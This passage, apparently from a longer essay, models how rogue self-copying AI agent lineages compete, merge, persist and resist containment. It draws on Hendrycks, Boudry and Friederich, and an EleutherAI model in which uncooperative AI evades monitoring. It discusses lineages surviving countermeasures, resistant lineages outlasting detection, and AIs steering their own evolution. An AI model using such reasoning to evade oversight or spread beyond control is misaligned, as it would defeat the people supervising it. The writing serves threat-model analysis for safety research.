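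Growth can also slow as a lineage gets larger, for example because its instances look for the same easy targets. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* considers an extreme case from chemistry, molecules that copy themselves from a template. These tend to grow parabolically, with a total growth rate proportional to the square root of the number of copies. Each copy then reproduces more slowly as its own type becomes common, so faster types no longer eliminate slower ones. When types compete for limited space, their final shares are proportional to the squares of their growth constants. A type that is 10% faster than its only rival ends with 55% of the space, instead of the 100% it would reach under exponential growth. Whether rogue agents would grow this way is unknown, but the exponential formula probably overstates how completely a leader wins.

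### What would keep several lineages going

The simplest way for more than one lineage to last is for each to occupy a separate niche, because the growth formula applies only to lineages that compete for the same things.

A second reason is that a lineage's instances are uniform, so one countermeasure can hit all of them at once. If a security update or a ban removes 90% of the leader and leaves its rivals alone, the ratio of its share to theirs falls by a factor of ten. At an advantage of 5% a week, the leader needs 46 weeks to make up the loss, so one such event every 46 weeks would cancel its advantage. A merged lineage could reduce this risk by keeping both of its original models running, but it would then have to maintain two.

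A winner may also break up from within. Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines AIs that change their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, with the least constrained drifting furthest from their original design. Even if only one copy in 1,000 had altered goals, a lineage that grew from one instance to about a million would include roughly 10,000 such instances. Exact copying of weights would prevent some of this, but instances that keep separate notes could still develop different goals. To remain a single decision-maker, the lineage would need to detect and remove instances whose goals had changed, which are the internal threats in Bostrom's definition.

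Newcomers can also maintain variety, even if they always lose. EleutherAI's 2026 model shows how a steady inflow prevents one type from taking over completely, though it describes the AI labour that companies use to build more AI, not escaped agents. Some of this labour is cooperative. The rest is uncooperative, meaning that later and better audits would flag it as misbehaviour and that it tends to produce the same behaviour in the next generation. Cooperative labour sometimes creates uncooperative AI by mistake, which is called leakage in the model. Monitoring and repairs then catch some of the uncooperative labour.

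A simplified version leaves out human labour and the output that filters destroy, and treats the two pools as equally good at reproducing themselves. If q is the uncooperative share, k is the fraction of cooperative work that leaks and f is the fraction of uncooperative production that repairs stop, the share settles where

q = (1 − f)(k(1 − q) + q)

The last bracket adds new leakage to the uncooperative pool's own reproduction. If 5% leaks and repairs stop 13%, the uncooperative pool's share settles at 25%. Without leakage, it would fall to zero.

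In EleutherAI's full model, uncooperative AI's share starts at 5% and also settles near 25% under the central assumptions. Uncooperative AI in this model develops ways to evade monitoring, so f changes over time. Halving the leakage or increasing monitoring to about three times its level would bring the share below 10%, the threshold EleutherAI uses for high risk. Under slightly more pessimistic assumptions, the uncooperative pool takes over completely. The share stays below 10% in only 35% of the simulated futures.

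The 25% figure is not a forecast. The model assumes all misbehaviour can pass itself on, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a tenth of it could, the share would settle around 1.5%. The model also holds leakage constant, and it becomes less reliable once the uncooperative pool is large enough to fight back.

The effect of the inflow is the part that carries over to rogue agents. Suppose escapes and careless releases add new rogue agents equal to 1% of the population each week, and the leading lineage has a 5% weekly advantage over them. As with the destructive agents in Ånestrand's scenario, the newcomers never disappear, and their share settles at about 20% (1% divided by 5%). Preventing new escapes would help defenders, but it could also help the leading lineage remove its last competitors.

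### Wild competitors or domesticated animals

None of this shows what kind of agent would win. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape AI development and that it tends to produce selfishness. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will usually do better, and its makers' competitors will copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans.

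On this definition, a selfish AI need not be hostile to other AIs. Two rogue lineages could defraud people and still keep every promise to each other. Selection would favour honest merging only if betrayal seldom worked. In the example of two equal agents, a successful betrayer gets 100, while honest partners get 50 each and fighters expect 35. Lineages that could check their partners would outcompete fighters, but those that trusted without checking would lose to betrayers.

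In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object to an earlier step. Natural selection in the broadest sense includes dog breeding, and many dogs are obedient because people stopped aggressive ones from reproducing. Companies likewise decide which AI models to develop, copy and discard, and mostly prefer helpful ones. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, which they judge by who controls reproduction. They don't equate it with safety, since an army could breed AIs to kill just as people have bred dogs to fight.

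EleutherAI treats the disagreement as an open question about how well uncooperative AI reproduces compared with cooperative AI. Its central estimate is that they reproduce equally well. If uncooperative AI were about 30% worse at reproducing, its share would stay below 10%, so the outcome depends heavily on a difference that nobody has measured.

Boudry and Friederich accept that the domestication reply mostly doesn't apply to agents outside human control. They say that AIs that copied themselves and competed for computing time and money would be dangerous for the reasons Hendrycks gives. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds that such AIs seem bound to be released at some point, by accident or on purpose.

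Domestication could still have a lasting influence. A reader of that essay points out that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into their ancestors. Rogue agents would likewise start with habits from their training, and selection would need time to remove them. Boudry thinks a drive to dominate would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve. A thousand generations would take 19 years at one a week, or less than three years at one a day. Rogue agents that pay for a company's model would also remain partly domesticated, because selection could change their text files but the company would still decide what the next model was like.

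Agents may also direct their own evolution instead of relying on blind selection. Boudry and Friederich note that intelligent AIs could plan how they evolve, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, expects evolvable AI to improve itself by design. Such planning makes the outcome harder to predict, because a lineage might deliberately preserve its original goals, good or bad, or remove any restraint that reduced its income.

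Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also disagree with Boudry about what happens when people fight back. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They warn that imperfect containment in an ecosystem selects for whatever evades it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects an arms race without a permanent winner, as with computer viruses, in which obedient AIs help to hunt the feral ones.

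Containment of this kind could produce a single dominant lineage. Suppose 100 of 100,000 rogue instances belong to a lineage that resists a new detection method, and each round of enforcement removes 99% of the others but only half of the resistant ones. After two rounds, about ten ordinary instances and 25 resistant ones remain, so the resistant lineage has grown from 0.1% of the population to about 70%. But only about 35 instances are left, and defenders have until they regrow to find a method that works on the resistant ones. Enforcement aimed at the largest lineage, by contrast, tends to preserve competitors.
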